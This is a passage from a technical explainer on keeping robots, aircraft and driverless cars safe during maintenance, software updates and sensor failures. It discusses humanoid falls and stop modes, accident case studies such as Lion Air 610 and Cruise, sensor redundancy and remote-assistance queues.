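ω = √(3g/L) = √(3 × 9.81 / 1.7) = 4.2 rad/s

speed of the top = ωL = √(3gL) = 7.1 m/s

Here m is the mass, which cancels out, and ω is the rotation speed on landing. An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.8 m/s. The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's survey weighs 66 kg. A rod of that mass lands with about 550 joules of energy, more than five times that of the 20 kg arm section in the earlier example.

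The robot falls slowly at first. A rod starting at rest with a five-degree lean takes about a second to reach 45 degrees, then hits the floor a quarter of a second later. A technician who mistakes the early movement for normal swaying has very little time to get away.

A robot's knees and hips usually fold when its motors lose power, so its head tends to hit the ground at a lower speed than the top of a toppling rigid rod. If brakes lock the joints, the robot falls more like the rod. Joint brakes, which hold up a fixed arm, can therefore make a humanoid's fall worse.

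### Cutting power at once or lowering the robot first

*Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by the technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controls, warns that cutting a walking humanoid's power immediately (a category 0 stop) can make matters worse because the robot can no longer catch itself or come down under control. The robot can instead sit, kneel or lie down before the power goes off. If it lowers its hips half a metre in two seconds, they move at an average of 0.25 m/s.

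The final pose has to be stable without the motors. If a seated robot's 0.8 m tall torso tips over like a rod, its top still lands at nearly 5 m/s.

A controlled descent also needs much more of the robot to be working. It needs a charged battery, motors, joint sensors, a tilt sensor, a computer and the links between them, as well as firm ground and enough room. The computer and sensors have to be fast. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, require the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. Each joint's control loop should take no more than a millisecond. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part, told the newspaper that a humanoid can barely move below 200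 updates a second.

During a repair, a technician may have unplugged modules that the robot's other stops depend on. Cutting the power needs little more than a working switch, so it may be the only stop left. Because the robot falls when switched off, this is a strong reason to support it before taking anything apart.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Even with every module working, a robot in the middle of a fast turn may be unable to stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops at many points in a task and recorded which ones failed. They then trained a neural network on the results to monitor the robot as it works and estimate whether a stop would succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state where stopping would make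 it fall.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a controller to stop a Unitree G1 humanoid, along with two estimates of whether the stop will work. One predicts the probability of success, and the other measures danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If either estimate is unfavourable in any of several recent readings, the robot switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement but do not hold a pose, and it falls.

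In simulation, the controller stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states based on recorded human movement. It became less reliable at around 2–3 m/s. The combined check approved about 3.9% of the stops that were going to fail.

Both methods make a stop during operation safer, but they aim to leave the robot standing with its motors on, so a technician still has to sit it down or support it before cutting the power. Sun and colleagues limited their monitor to a known task and environment, so its estimates may not hold for a robot with a missing arm.

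Long and colleagues cite an earlier fall predictor, SafeFall, which has a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and gives more than 400 milliseconds of warning. That much warning may be enough for the robot to soften its landing, but a person needs about half of it to start reacting and, at a walking pace, would move less than 30 cm in the time left.

### The suspended Unitree robots

In 2025, two videos showed Unitree H1 humanoids thrashing while suspended near their handlers. The H1 is 180 cm tall, weighs 47 kg and can produce a joint torque of 360 N·m. At the end of a 0.9 m leg, that torque produces a force of 400 N.

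One video from May shows a Unitree H1 swinging its arms and legs close to two people working on it. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's theory that a tether attached to the robot's head had affected its balance control, causing violent corrections as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed this, and New Atlas suggested that the handlers might instead have run a program that malfunctioned. The YouTube channel placed the robot at a public event, but *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) places it in a Chinese factory.

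The other video, from July, shows an H1 belonging to REK, a robot-combat company, thrashing on a crane until the whole apparatus crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. REK's Cix Liv explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is the program that turns sensor readings into joint commands.

Liv's account is first-hand and physically plausible, but Ngo reports that nobody had independently verified the video and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked viewers to make the video go viral to help pay for repairs.

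### Why a hanging robot can thrash

A balance reflex works by pushing against the floor. If someone shoves a standing robot, the controller can move a foot to the capture point, the place where a step would bring the body to rest. In a simple model, its distance ahead of the body's centre of mass is

distance = v√(h/g)

where v is the speed of the centre of mass and h its height. For a centre of mass 0.9 m high moving at 0.5 m/s, the foot has to land about 15 cm ahead. The floor then pushes back, the body slows, and the next reading shows that the correction worked.

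When the robot is hanging, its foot doesn't reach the ground. The measured tilt remains, so the controller commands another step. Swinging a leg forward can also tip the hanging torso forward, which the tilt sensor registers as a new disturbance.

A toy calculation shows how the movement can grow. Suppose that each correction removes a share c of the tilt, so that

new tilt = old tilt × (1 − c)

If c is 0.8 on the floor, each correction removes 80% of the tilt, so a five-degree tilt falls to one degree after one correction and 0.2 degrees after two. If corrections have no effect in the air, c is zero and the robot keeps correcting a tilt that stays at five degrees. If each correction in the air makes the tilt 30% worse, c is −0.3 and the tilt passes 18 degrees after five corrections. As with integral windup, the error persists because the controller's output cannot remove it, but here the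 limbs keep moving.

The neural network in a learned policy produces commands for any set of sensor readings, including combinations that never came up in training. Those commands may be useless or violent, because training never corrected them.

Long and colleagues' stop policy shows how such a network could fail to detect that a robot is hanging. Its inputs are the direction of gravity, the body's rotation speed, the joints' positions and speeds, and the previous command. They do not include height or foot contact, so they do not directly distinguish a hanging robot from a standing one. Including the previous command also means that a violent command can influence the next one. REK's policy may have used different inputs.

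How well a system performs outside its training data can also depend on what that data contained. When Long and colleagues trained their system on walking and tested it on imitated human movements, it fell in 1.31% of trials. When they trained it on imitated human movements and tested it on walking, it fell in 7.99%. Both tests involved ordinary body movements, so even the better result is weak evidence of how a robot would behave on a hoist.

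A separate check for weight on the feet would detect the problem more directly. If both feet lose contact for longer than they would in a normal step or jump, the controller can switch to damping. This is a good response when the robot's weight is on a hoist, but a poor one when the robot is in mid-air after a long jump.

### A servicing procedure

The steps below are a suggested sequence for a two-legged robot. The manufacturer's instructions take priority.

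1. Clear everyone from the area the robot could fall into or reach with its limbs. Prather and Keller give a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height as one example, with its shape adjusted for the robot's speed. The area also has to allow for a hanging robot swinging and for the hoist itself falling.
2. Support the robot. If it can sit or lie in a stable pose, have it do so and switch it off before anyone approaches to attach the hoist. If it has to stay standing, bring it to a gantry where someone can attach the line from outside the fall area.
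3. Take up the slack, then disable the balance policy before lifting the robot's feet off the floor. Make sure that no supervising program can restart the policy.
4. If a test needs powered joints, limit their torque and speed and move one joint at a time from outside the limbs' reach.
5. Remove the battery before doing any work that does not need power. Support limbs that could drop, and wait for the capacitors to discharge.
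6. When the work is finished, refit the battery with movement still disabled. Lower the robot until both feet are flat and carrying weight, clear the area again, and only then restore the normal limits and enable the balance policy. Keep the hoist attached until the robot has stood steadily.

Slack in the strap increases the load on the hoist when the robot falls. Suppose a 47 kg robot drops 20 cm before the strap catches it, and the strap then stretches 5 cm. If the strap behaves like a spring, the peak force is about 4,600 newtons, ten times the robot's weight. A hoist that easily holds the robot at rest could break or tip over under that load.

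The procedure limits speed as well as torque because a torque limit alone does not make the limbs safe. At 36 N·m, a tenth of the H1's maximum torque, the foot of an 8 kg leg 0.9 m long can still reach about 3 m/s after 0.2 seconds, ignoring gravity.

The right kind of stop also changes during the job:

| Robot's situation | Suitable stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standing unsupported, with balance control working | Controlled descent, then power off | The motors can lower the body |
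| Standing unsupported, with balance control faulty | Clear the fall area, then cut power | A controlled descent may not work |
| Hanging with its full weight on the hoist | Cut power at once | The hoist holds the robot, and balance control could make it thrash |
| Sitting or lying in a stable pose | Cut power at once | The robot no longer needs its motors to stay in place |

An emergency stop that always starts a controlled descent could prolong the danger in an incident like REK's, because it would keep the motors on and might run the same kind of balance control that was causing the thrashing. In maintenance mode, the emergency stop needs to be able to cut power immediately once the hoist is carrying the robot.

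### Digit and the technician

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's stop functions changed. The third generation began with only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. Unplugging the controller for servicing could presumably have made Digit fall too.

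In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced a controlled (category 1) stop. The company also put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and emergency stop buttons on its body and on a wireless pendant. The pendant is especially useful during maintenance, because anyone who presses the button on the robot's body is standing where the robot could fall. Agility still kept its working robots behind barriers.

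Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work alongside people. It is due to ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The robot also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. However, legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

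All three responses make sense for a coworker walking past, but a technician comes close on purpose and stays there, often with a hand on the robot. If the robot steps away, it could pull on a cable or move into someone standing behind it. If it stops and stays standing, it is still balancing under power, so a hard tug on a stuck part could trigger a corrective step.

Sitting is the most useful of the three because it lowers the robot's centre of mass. But it can also close gaps at the hips and knees, and the robot may sit on a technician crouching beside its feet. A hand under a 66 kg robot could bear up to about 650 newtons, even if the robot comes down gently. If the robot is on a hoist, sitting could fold its legs up into someone working beside them.

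The robot might also stand up again too soon. If it resumes work when it no longer detects anyone, a technician could trigger the restart by covering a camera or moving into a blind spot.

A technician could avoid these problems by staying out of the robot's reach, ordering it to sit, and selecting maintenance mode once it has finished sitting. In that mode, detecting a person should be able to block a movement but never start one. The robot should stay seated until someone outside the fall area confirms that everyone is clear and deliberately enables it.

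### ISO 25785-1 and the IEEE proposals

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not cover a robot that falls when it loses power. A new standard, which ISO lists as a committee draft under consultation, will. ISO 25785-1 applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Agility Robotics proposed the standard and is helping to write it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

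The draft covers robots with any number of legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, robots that people ride or wear, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It probably would not cover REK's remotely piloted fighting robots. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications. The published scope of Part 1 includes all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse but does not mention maintenance by name.

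The IEEE study group's report is not a standard. Oitzman (2025) reports in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that more than 60 people contributed and that Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected the resulting standards to take another 18 to 36 months.

Prather and Keller argue that existing ways of grading safety functions do not suit balance control. Those grades rely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, but a humanoid can fall even when every component works, because balance also depends on its pose, its speed and the floor. Many standards also require that a stop introduce "no new hazards", but a humanoid may have to step or swing an arm to stop without falling.

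The report therefore recommends measuring how often robots succeed at specific tasks and setting a minimum success rate for each use. Its sample tests cover standing while being pushed, walking, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall and interacting with people. It also suggests controllers that steer a falling robot away from anyone nearby, along with soft contact points, airbags and overhead gantries.

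None of the six sample tests involves lifting a robot with its balance policy running. A lift test could measure how long the policy takes to shut down after the feet lose contact, and how far the limbs move in that time. Testers could repeat it with the robot partly supported and with a foot sensor unplugged, since both can happen during a repair.

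## Updating software, replacing parts and returning the machine to service

Suppose the plant replaces the part sensor in the example cell with the safer type, which sends a signal only when it detects a part. The old sensor sent a signal only when the fixture was empty, and the controller's program still treats a missing signal as a part in the fixture. If someone restarts the cell before updating the program, the arm will reach for a part whenever the fixture is empty.

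### An update, step by step

Before an update starts, the machine has to be stationary, with nobody in reach and every raised load on a solid support. Updating usually restarts the controller, and the motors may stop supporting weight while it restarts. A mobile robot also needs enough charge to finish the update and to undo it if it fails. An installation that takes 20 minutes at 60 watts uses 20 watt-hours, and reversing it could use another 20. With 10 more for restarts and tests, the robot needs 50 watt-hours, a tenth of a 500 watt-hour battery, on top of its normal reserve. If the battery runs out partway through, the robot may have an incomplete program and no power to hold its pose.

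The technician then checks that the new software is compatible with the machine's hardware, its calibration data and the software in its other modules. For example, an updated planner might send speeds in millimetres per second to an arm controller that still uses metres per second. The controller would interpret a command of 250 mm/s as 250 m/s, and the arm would move as fast as its remaining limits allow. To prevent this, the manufacturer can publish a list of tested combinations, and the safety controller can keep the motors off unless the modules match one of them.

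Many devices have two partitions, or separate areas of memory, for their software. The installer copies the new version to the spare partition and leaves the old version intact. It then verifies the copy with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, and sets the controller to start from that partition. If the power fails during copying, the controller can still start the old version. On a machine with only one partition, the same failure can leave software that does not start or that starts with default settings.

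While the new version is being copied, the old one is still running with all its reflexes, so a mobile robot could resume its route unless someone has put it in maintenance mode. A spare partition may not protect calibration data and safety settings, because both versions often share them. If the new version converts a shared file to a format the old one cannot read, reverting to the old version will not restore the file. The technician therefore needs a separate copy of those files.

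The first restart should happen with the motors disabled. Some machines move every joint to a reference position when they start, and others may carry out commands stored before the shutdown. With the motors off, the technician can see on a screen what the machine would have done.

A self-test then checks that the program is complete, that every module reports the expected version, and that the sensors and brakes respond. It must also check that the calibration data belong to this machine. Many self-tests detect a missing signal but not a wrong one. The half-updated example cell could pass such a test, because the new sensor sends a valid signal that the program interprets backwards.

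If the update works on one machine, the operator installs it on a few more before updating the rest of the fleet. During this staged release, some robots run the old version and others run the new one. If the new version changes which robot gives way at a junction, two robots running different versions may both wait or both go.

Small early stages reveal only frequent faults. Suppose that a fault affects one machine in 200 on any given day:

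chance of seeing the fault = 1 − 0.995^(machines × days)

10 machines for 1 day: 5%

10 machines for 14 days: 50%

100 machines for 14 days: 99.9%

In October 2025, Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids in the United States. Owners reported that the installation seemed to succeed but that their cars later lost power, sometimes while moving. Stellantis withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. Parking the car for the installation did not protect these drivers, because the fault appeared only after the car was back in use. Sending the update to a smaller group first, and waiting several days while those cars were driven, might have limited the number of cars affected.

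If a self-test fails or an update does not report success in time, an automatic rollback returns the machine to the previous software version. This rollback is itself a defensive reflex, and it can restart the machine while a technician is examining the fault. It can also create a new mismatch between software and hardware. In the example cell, a rollback would restore the old program but not the old sensor, and the arm would again reach into an empty fixture. A rollback should therefore cover every module that changed, end with the motors disabled, and wait for a person to confirm that the hardware matches the restored software.

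### UN Regulation 156

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. It does not cover factory robots. The United States does not apply it, so it did not govern the Jeep update there.

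Zastrow (2021), in slides for Stellantis, says the aim of the requirements for software updates is to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, the official permission to sell that model. One set of requirements covers the manufacturer's system for managing updates. The manufacturer has to assess whether each update affects the approval and keep track of which software is on which vehicle. It can do this with an RXSWIN, an identification number for the software relevant to a particular regulation. For steering, which Regulation 79 covers, it is an R79SWIN.

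Other requirements apply to the vehicle. For an over-the-air update, it must have enough power to complete the installation and to recover from a failure. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update ends. The user must be told about the update beforehand and, afterwards, whether it succeeded. The software company itemis notes that the regulation also applies to updates that a workshop installs by cable.

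If an update fails, the regulation lets the manufacturer either restore the previous version or put the vehicle into a safe state. A car that won't start but is parked harmlessly in a driveway could arguably count as being in a safe state. Commercial summaries can make the rule sound stricter. The testing company UL writes that it must be possible to restore the previous state, and itemis writes that a failed update must not leave the vehicle inoperable.

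The regulation also covers over-the-air updates that require a skilled action to complete, such as recalibrating a sensor. These updates may proceed only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process. This does not guarantee that the person will do the calibration correctly.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest standard. Manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet a new series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

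### Lion Air 610, 2018

Faulty maintenance can make a reflex dangerous even when its program has no fault. This is documented in more detail for aircraft accidents than for robot accidents, because flight recorders log sensor readings and automatic responses.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that an engineer in Denpasar had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which uses a vane to measure the angle at which air meets the wing, the day before the crash. The old sensor had an intermittent wiring fault, and the refurbished replacement read about 21 degrees too high.

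Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired the replacement sensor in 2017. It had no written instructions for its alternative calibration equipment, and KNKT found that the equipment could introduce an error into both of the sensor's measuring elements. The US aviation regulator later revoked the company's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

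The engineer in Denpasar still had a chance to catch the error. The recommended installation test needed a fixture the station did not have. The alternative was to move the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and read the angle on a computer each time. The engineer called the result satisfactory but did not record the angles, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. Photographs the engineer supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. Later tests confirmed that the alternative method could detect an error of this size, but KNKT could not establish what happened during the original test. A separate built-in test after the replacement had reported "No Current Faults".

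The false angle triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack is high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The pilots could counter it with electric trim switches, but this also reset MCAS, which could activate again five seconds later. It moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so its maximum movement of 2.5 degrees took roughly nine seconds. Boeing had simulated a false activation of only 0.6 degrees and assumed that pilots would respond promptly and fully correct the trim each time.

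The captain countered MCAS repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. The force on the control column rose to 103 pounds, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The same sensor had caused the same problem on the previous flight. That crew regained control by switching off the electric stabiliser trim, but they left this and the continuous stall warning out of their maintenance report, which listed a warning light and disagreements in speed and altitude. An engineer in Jakarta flushed air-pressure equipment, cleaned a connector, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft for its last flight.

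KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. A careful installation test would probably have prevented this crash, but one bad repair should not have been enough to make a protective system endanger the aircraft.

### Airbus A400M, 2015

An Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on 9 May 2015 during a test flight before delivery, killing four of the six crew. The Spanish military's accident report is confidential, but *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes its findings, based on extracts and accounts from three people familiar with the inquiry.

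Airbus workers' first attempt to install engine software failed and erased data for three of the four engines, and the next upload did not restore it. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* identifies the erased data as torque calibration parameters, which are unique to each engine and which its computer needs to work.

After the failed installation, someone needed to confirm that every engine still had its own data. Seven months earlier, the engine makers had warned Airbus and the European regulator that an installation error could erase data and that technicians might get no alert before take-off. Investigators concluded that the precautions taken after that warning were insufficient. Airbus and the engine makers also disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software, so a return-to-service procedure should name the person who confirms the result.

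After lift-off, the three engines stuck at maximum power. The crew pulled the power levers back because air traffic controllers had told them to stay at 1,500 feet. According to Airbus's statement in Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M*, the engines dropped to flight idle and stayed there despite the crew's attempts to regain power.

Freezing the power can be a reasonable response to a lost signal in one engine, because the engine keeps producing thrust. In this case, the power froze in three engines at once, and the crew did not know that they could get only full power or idle. Some experts have argued that the pilots should have ignored the controllers and climbed before touching the levers. The investigators found that the pilots had no training for this failure and that the aircraft's troubleshooting system did not help them.

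### XL Airways 888T, 2008

A leased Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast on 27 November 2008, when XL Airways Germany was about to return it to its owner. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, states that the crew lost control while checking the aircraft's stall protection. All seven people on board died.

The Flight Safety Foundation, in its account of BEA's final report, traces the failure to a wash three days earlier. Workers rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water. The maintenance manual required them to tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors first, which they probably did not do properly. Water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet, leaving two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal angles in cruise.

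To check the protection, a pilot slows the aircraft until the automatic system intervenes. The manual sets a minimum height of about 10,000 feet. It also requires pilots to review the speeds at which the protection should act and to decide how to stop the test if it doesn't. The crew started at about 4,000 feet without reviewing these limits. The captain pulled the stick all the way back, but the protection did not respond because the frozen sensors still indicated a cruising angle.

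Another automatic function, the trim system, was still working and moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. The third sensor then triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full power and pushed the stick forward, but the stabiliser and the extra thrust kept pushing the nose up. During the upset, the flight controls changed to a mode that required manual trim, which the captain did not use. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

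*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking whether it worked. Anyone checking a reflex has to plan for the possibility that it will fail, which on this flight would have meant flying higher and setting a minimum speed at which to abandon the test.

### Comparing two sensors or three

The recorder on Lion Air 610 logged 18 degrees from the left sensor and −3 degrees from the right at the same moment. At least one was wrong, but it was impossible to tell which from the two readings alone. Averaging them would have given 7.5 degrees, which is more than 10 degrees from both. A third sensor can usually show which reading is wrong, unless two sensors share the same fault. The table adds invented third readings to illustrate both situations.

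| Situation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | What a comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, two sensors | 18° | −3° | None | The sensors disagree, and either could be wrong |
| Lion Air 610 with an invented third sensor | 18° | −3° | −2° | Sensor 1 is probably wrong |
| XL 888T with an invented third reading | 4.2° | 3.7° | 15° | Sensor 3 appears wrong, although it is the only one working |

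Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. But the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air's aircraft did not have the indicator. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for both the pilots and the engineers to diagnose. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to act only when both sensors agree and to activate only once in response to a false angle, according to Flightradar24.

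Suppose that each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

one sensor wrong: 0.001

at least one of two wrong: 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

at least two of three wrong: 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

With two sensors, the machine must stop or switch off the reflex about twice as often as a single sensor fails, but it is much less likely to act on a false reading. With three, it can continue after one fault. These figures assume independent faults. If one wash in 10,000 blocks two sensors, that shared cause is about 33 times as likely as two independent faults. Maintenance often creates shared causes because the same person services all the sensors with the same tool or hose.

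A system that votes between sensors also needs the plausibility check for constant readings described earlier. The two frozen XL vanes gave matching readings, but they did not move as the aircraft descended and slowed.

### Checks before the machine goes back to work

The accidents suggest a sequence for returning a robot to service. It assumes that everyone stays outside the danger zone whenever the motors have power. A job that needs someone inside the zone with the motors powered requires the maintenance mode described earlier.

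1. Compare redundant sensors with each other and with an outside reference. With the motors isolated and the arm supported, the technician can set a joint to marked positions and write down each reading beside its permitted range. The outside reference matters because two sensors can share an error. Earlier readings help too. FlightGlobal describes a Transavia 737 on which one angle sensor had drifted away from the other over three years, in steps that grew longer. It triggered alerts only after a maintenance visit.

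2. Test each reflex with a safe stimulus. For the part sensor, someone can block the beam with the motors off and check that the controller registers a part, then clear it and check for an empty fixture. To test collision detection, the arm can move slowly into a padded force gauge. The team decides beforehand what reading counts as a failure and how to stop the arm if it does not react.

3. Restore every bypass. Each jumper wire, muted sensor, changed threshold and protective cover needs an entry in a list when someone installs or changes it, and a signature when someone reverses the change. The tape that keeps water out of an aircraft's sensor can also stop the sensor from working if it stays on.

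4. Clear stored commands, integral terms and old sensor readings from the controller, the fleet software and any device that was offline.

5. Restart deliberately from outside the danger zone, with the same empty-cell check, reset and separate start command as after work in maintenance mode.

Testing a reflex before checking its sensors can itself cause an accident, as it did on the XL flight. But checking the sensors on the ground would probably not have been enough, because the water froze only at altitude. The first cycles after maintenance should therefore run slowly, with nobody inside, and include the temperatures, loads and movements that could expose a hidden fault.

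Operators also need to report every protective response during those first cycles, including any they overrode. If a robot makes three unexplained protective stops and the operator records only a "sensor fault", the next technician may replace another good part. If the previous Lion Air crew had reported the stall warning and their use of the trim switches, the engineer in Jakarta could have had a reason to question the new sensor.

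## Keeping driverless vehicles safe when a sensor, a link or remote help fails

Designers of driverless cars have to decide in advance where a car should stop if it loses a sensor, and how it should get there. The sensor may fail in the middle lane of an expressway with passengers aboard, where the car cannot safely wait for repair as a factory robot can behind its fence.

### Where to stop

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the automated vehicle vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, and leaving the conditions the system was designed for among the reasons for ending a trip.

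A car reaches this condition by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. The two simplest in ISO 23793-1 are a straight stop and a stop in lane, according to the abstract in ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents*. The table adds two harder manoeuvres. Its entries are a general guide, and a particular car may need more than they list.

| Manoeuvre | What has to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car can leave its lane on a bend |
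| Stop in lane | Brakes, steering, a recent estimate of where the lane runs | Traffic behind may hit the car |
| Pull over | All of that, plus sensors to the side and rear and a free space at the roadside | The car may hit a cyclist or someone at the kerb |
| Continue to a safe place | Nearly everything, for several minutes, perhaps at low speed | The fault may get worse on the way |

None of these needs a link to the operator, as long as the car carries its own map and can choose where to stop on its own.

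The definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's scale of automation levels, leaves open how good the stopping place has to be. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2022), a law and technology centre, calls the definition ambiguous. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. In *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft UN rules, SAE noted that the text does not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, so a stop in a fast lane could be recorded as a success.

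UNECE's *ADS*, a proposed amendment, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a term that doesn't imply the risk is as low as it could be. The main regulation, No. 185, is still a draft. According to a United Nations (2026) notice, it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months.

### How a stopped car endangers other people

Suppose that a driverless car has stopped in an expressway lane at night. A driver approaches at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) behind a lorry, which swerves around the stopped car and reveals it 40 m ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s²:

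distance covered before braking = 22.2 × 1.5 = 33 m

distance left for braking = 40 − 33 = 7 m

speed on impact = √(22.2² − 2 × 7 × 6.7) ≈ 20 m/s, or 72 km/h

The driver needed about 69 m to stop. Passengers in the stopped car can either stay and risk a collision like this one or get out and walk across the traffic. On a quiet street at 30 km/h, the same stop would probably cause only annoyance.

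Other drivers can usually get around one stopped driverless car, but two stopped side by side block a two-lane road, even for ambulances. Faults inside individual cars rarely cause this, because they happen at different times. But a failed mobile network or a citywide blackout affects every car at once, and cars running the same software are likely to respond in the same way.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

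On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, examines the crash using the investigation report that Cruise commissioned and the technical root cause analysis published with it. According to the report, the car dragged the woman because it had not detected her beneath it and was moving to reach a minimal risk condition. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic.

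In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman explains that the software had lost track of the woman after the other car hit her. When the software began the pull-over, it no longer took into account that the robotaxi had just run over a presumed pedestrian. One camera could partly see her legs, but the software did not detect them.

Pulling over is normally better than stopping in a lane, but here it was much worse because the decision rule had selected a response for a different kind of crash. Koopman suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a robotaxi should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. A person might well have caught the mistake, since Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The company's own crisis team did not work out that it had happened until early the next morning, and Cruise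 did not volunteer the information to regulators.

### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

Asking a person first can cause delays, as it did in the same city two years later. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

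Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It attributes most of the gridlock to the power cut. Waymo's share of the gridlock is hard to judge because the company does not report the number of requests, the number of remote workers, or how long cars waited.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that Waymo's cars appeared to have stopped in intersections and lanes of moving traffic, and that some were blocking others. He says a car that pauses in a lane for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at SAE's level 3, which requires a person ready to take over. Waymo's cars are supposed to be level 4, which means they reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

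Before Waymo published its account, Smith offered three possible explanations. The wireless links might have been down, the cars might have rejected the remote advice, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. The backlog that Waymo later described is closest to the third. Smith warned that poor queue management can create "spiraling delays", longer than the staff shortage alone would cause.

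### How a remote-help queue fills up

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars and 20 remote helpers shows how quickly this can happen. During a blackout, each moving car asks for help every 10 minutes on average and stops until it gets an answer. Each request takes a helper 30 seconds.

requests with every car moving = 1,000 / 10 = 100 a minute

requests the helpers can answer = 20 / 0.5 = 40 a minute

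The queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest make only 40 requests a minute:

cars moving = 40 × 10 = 400

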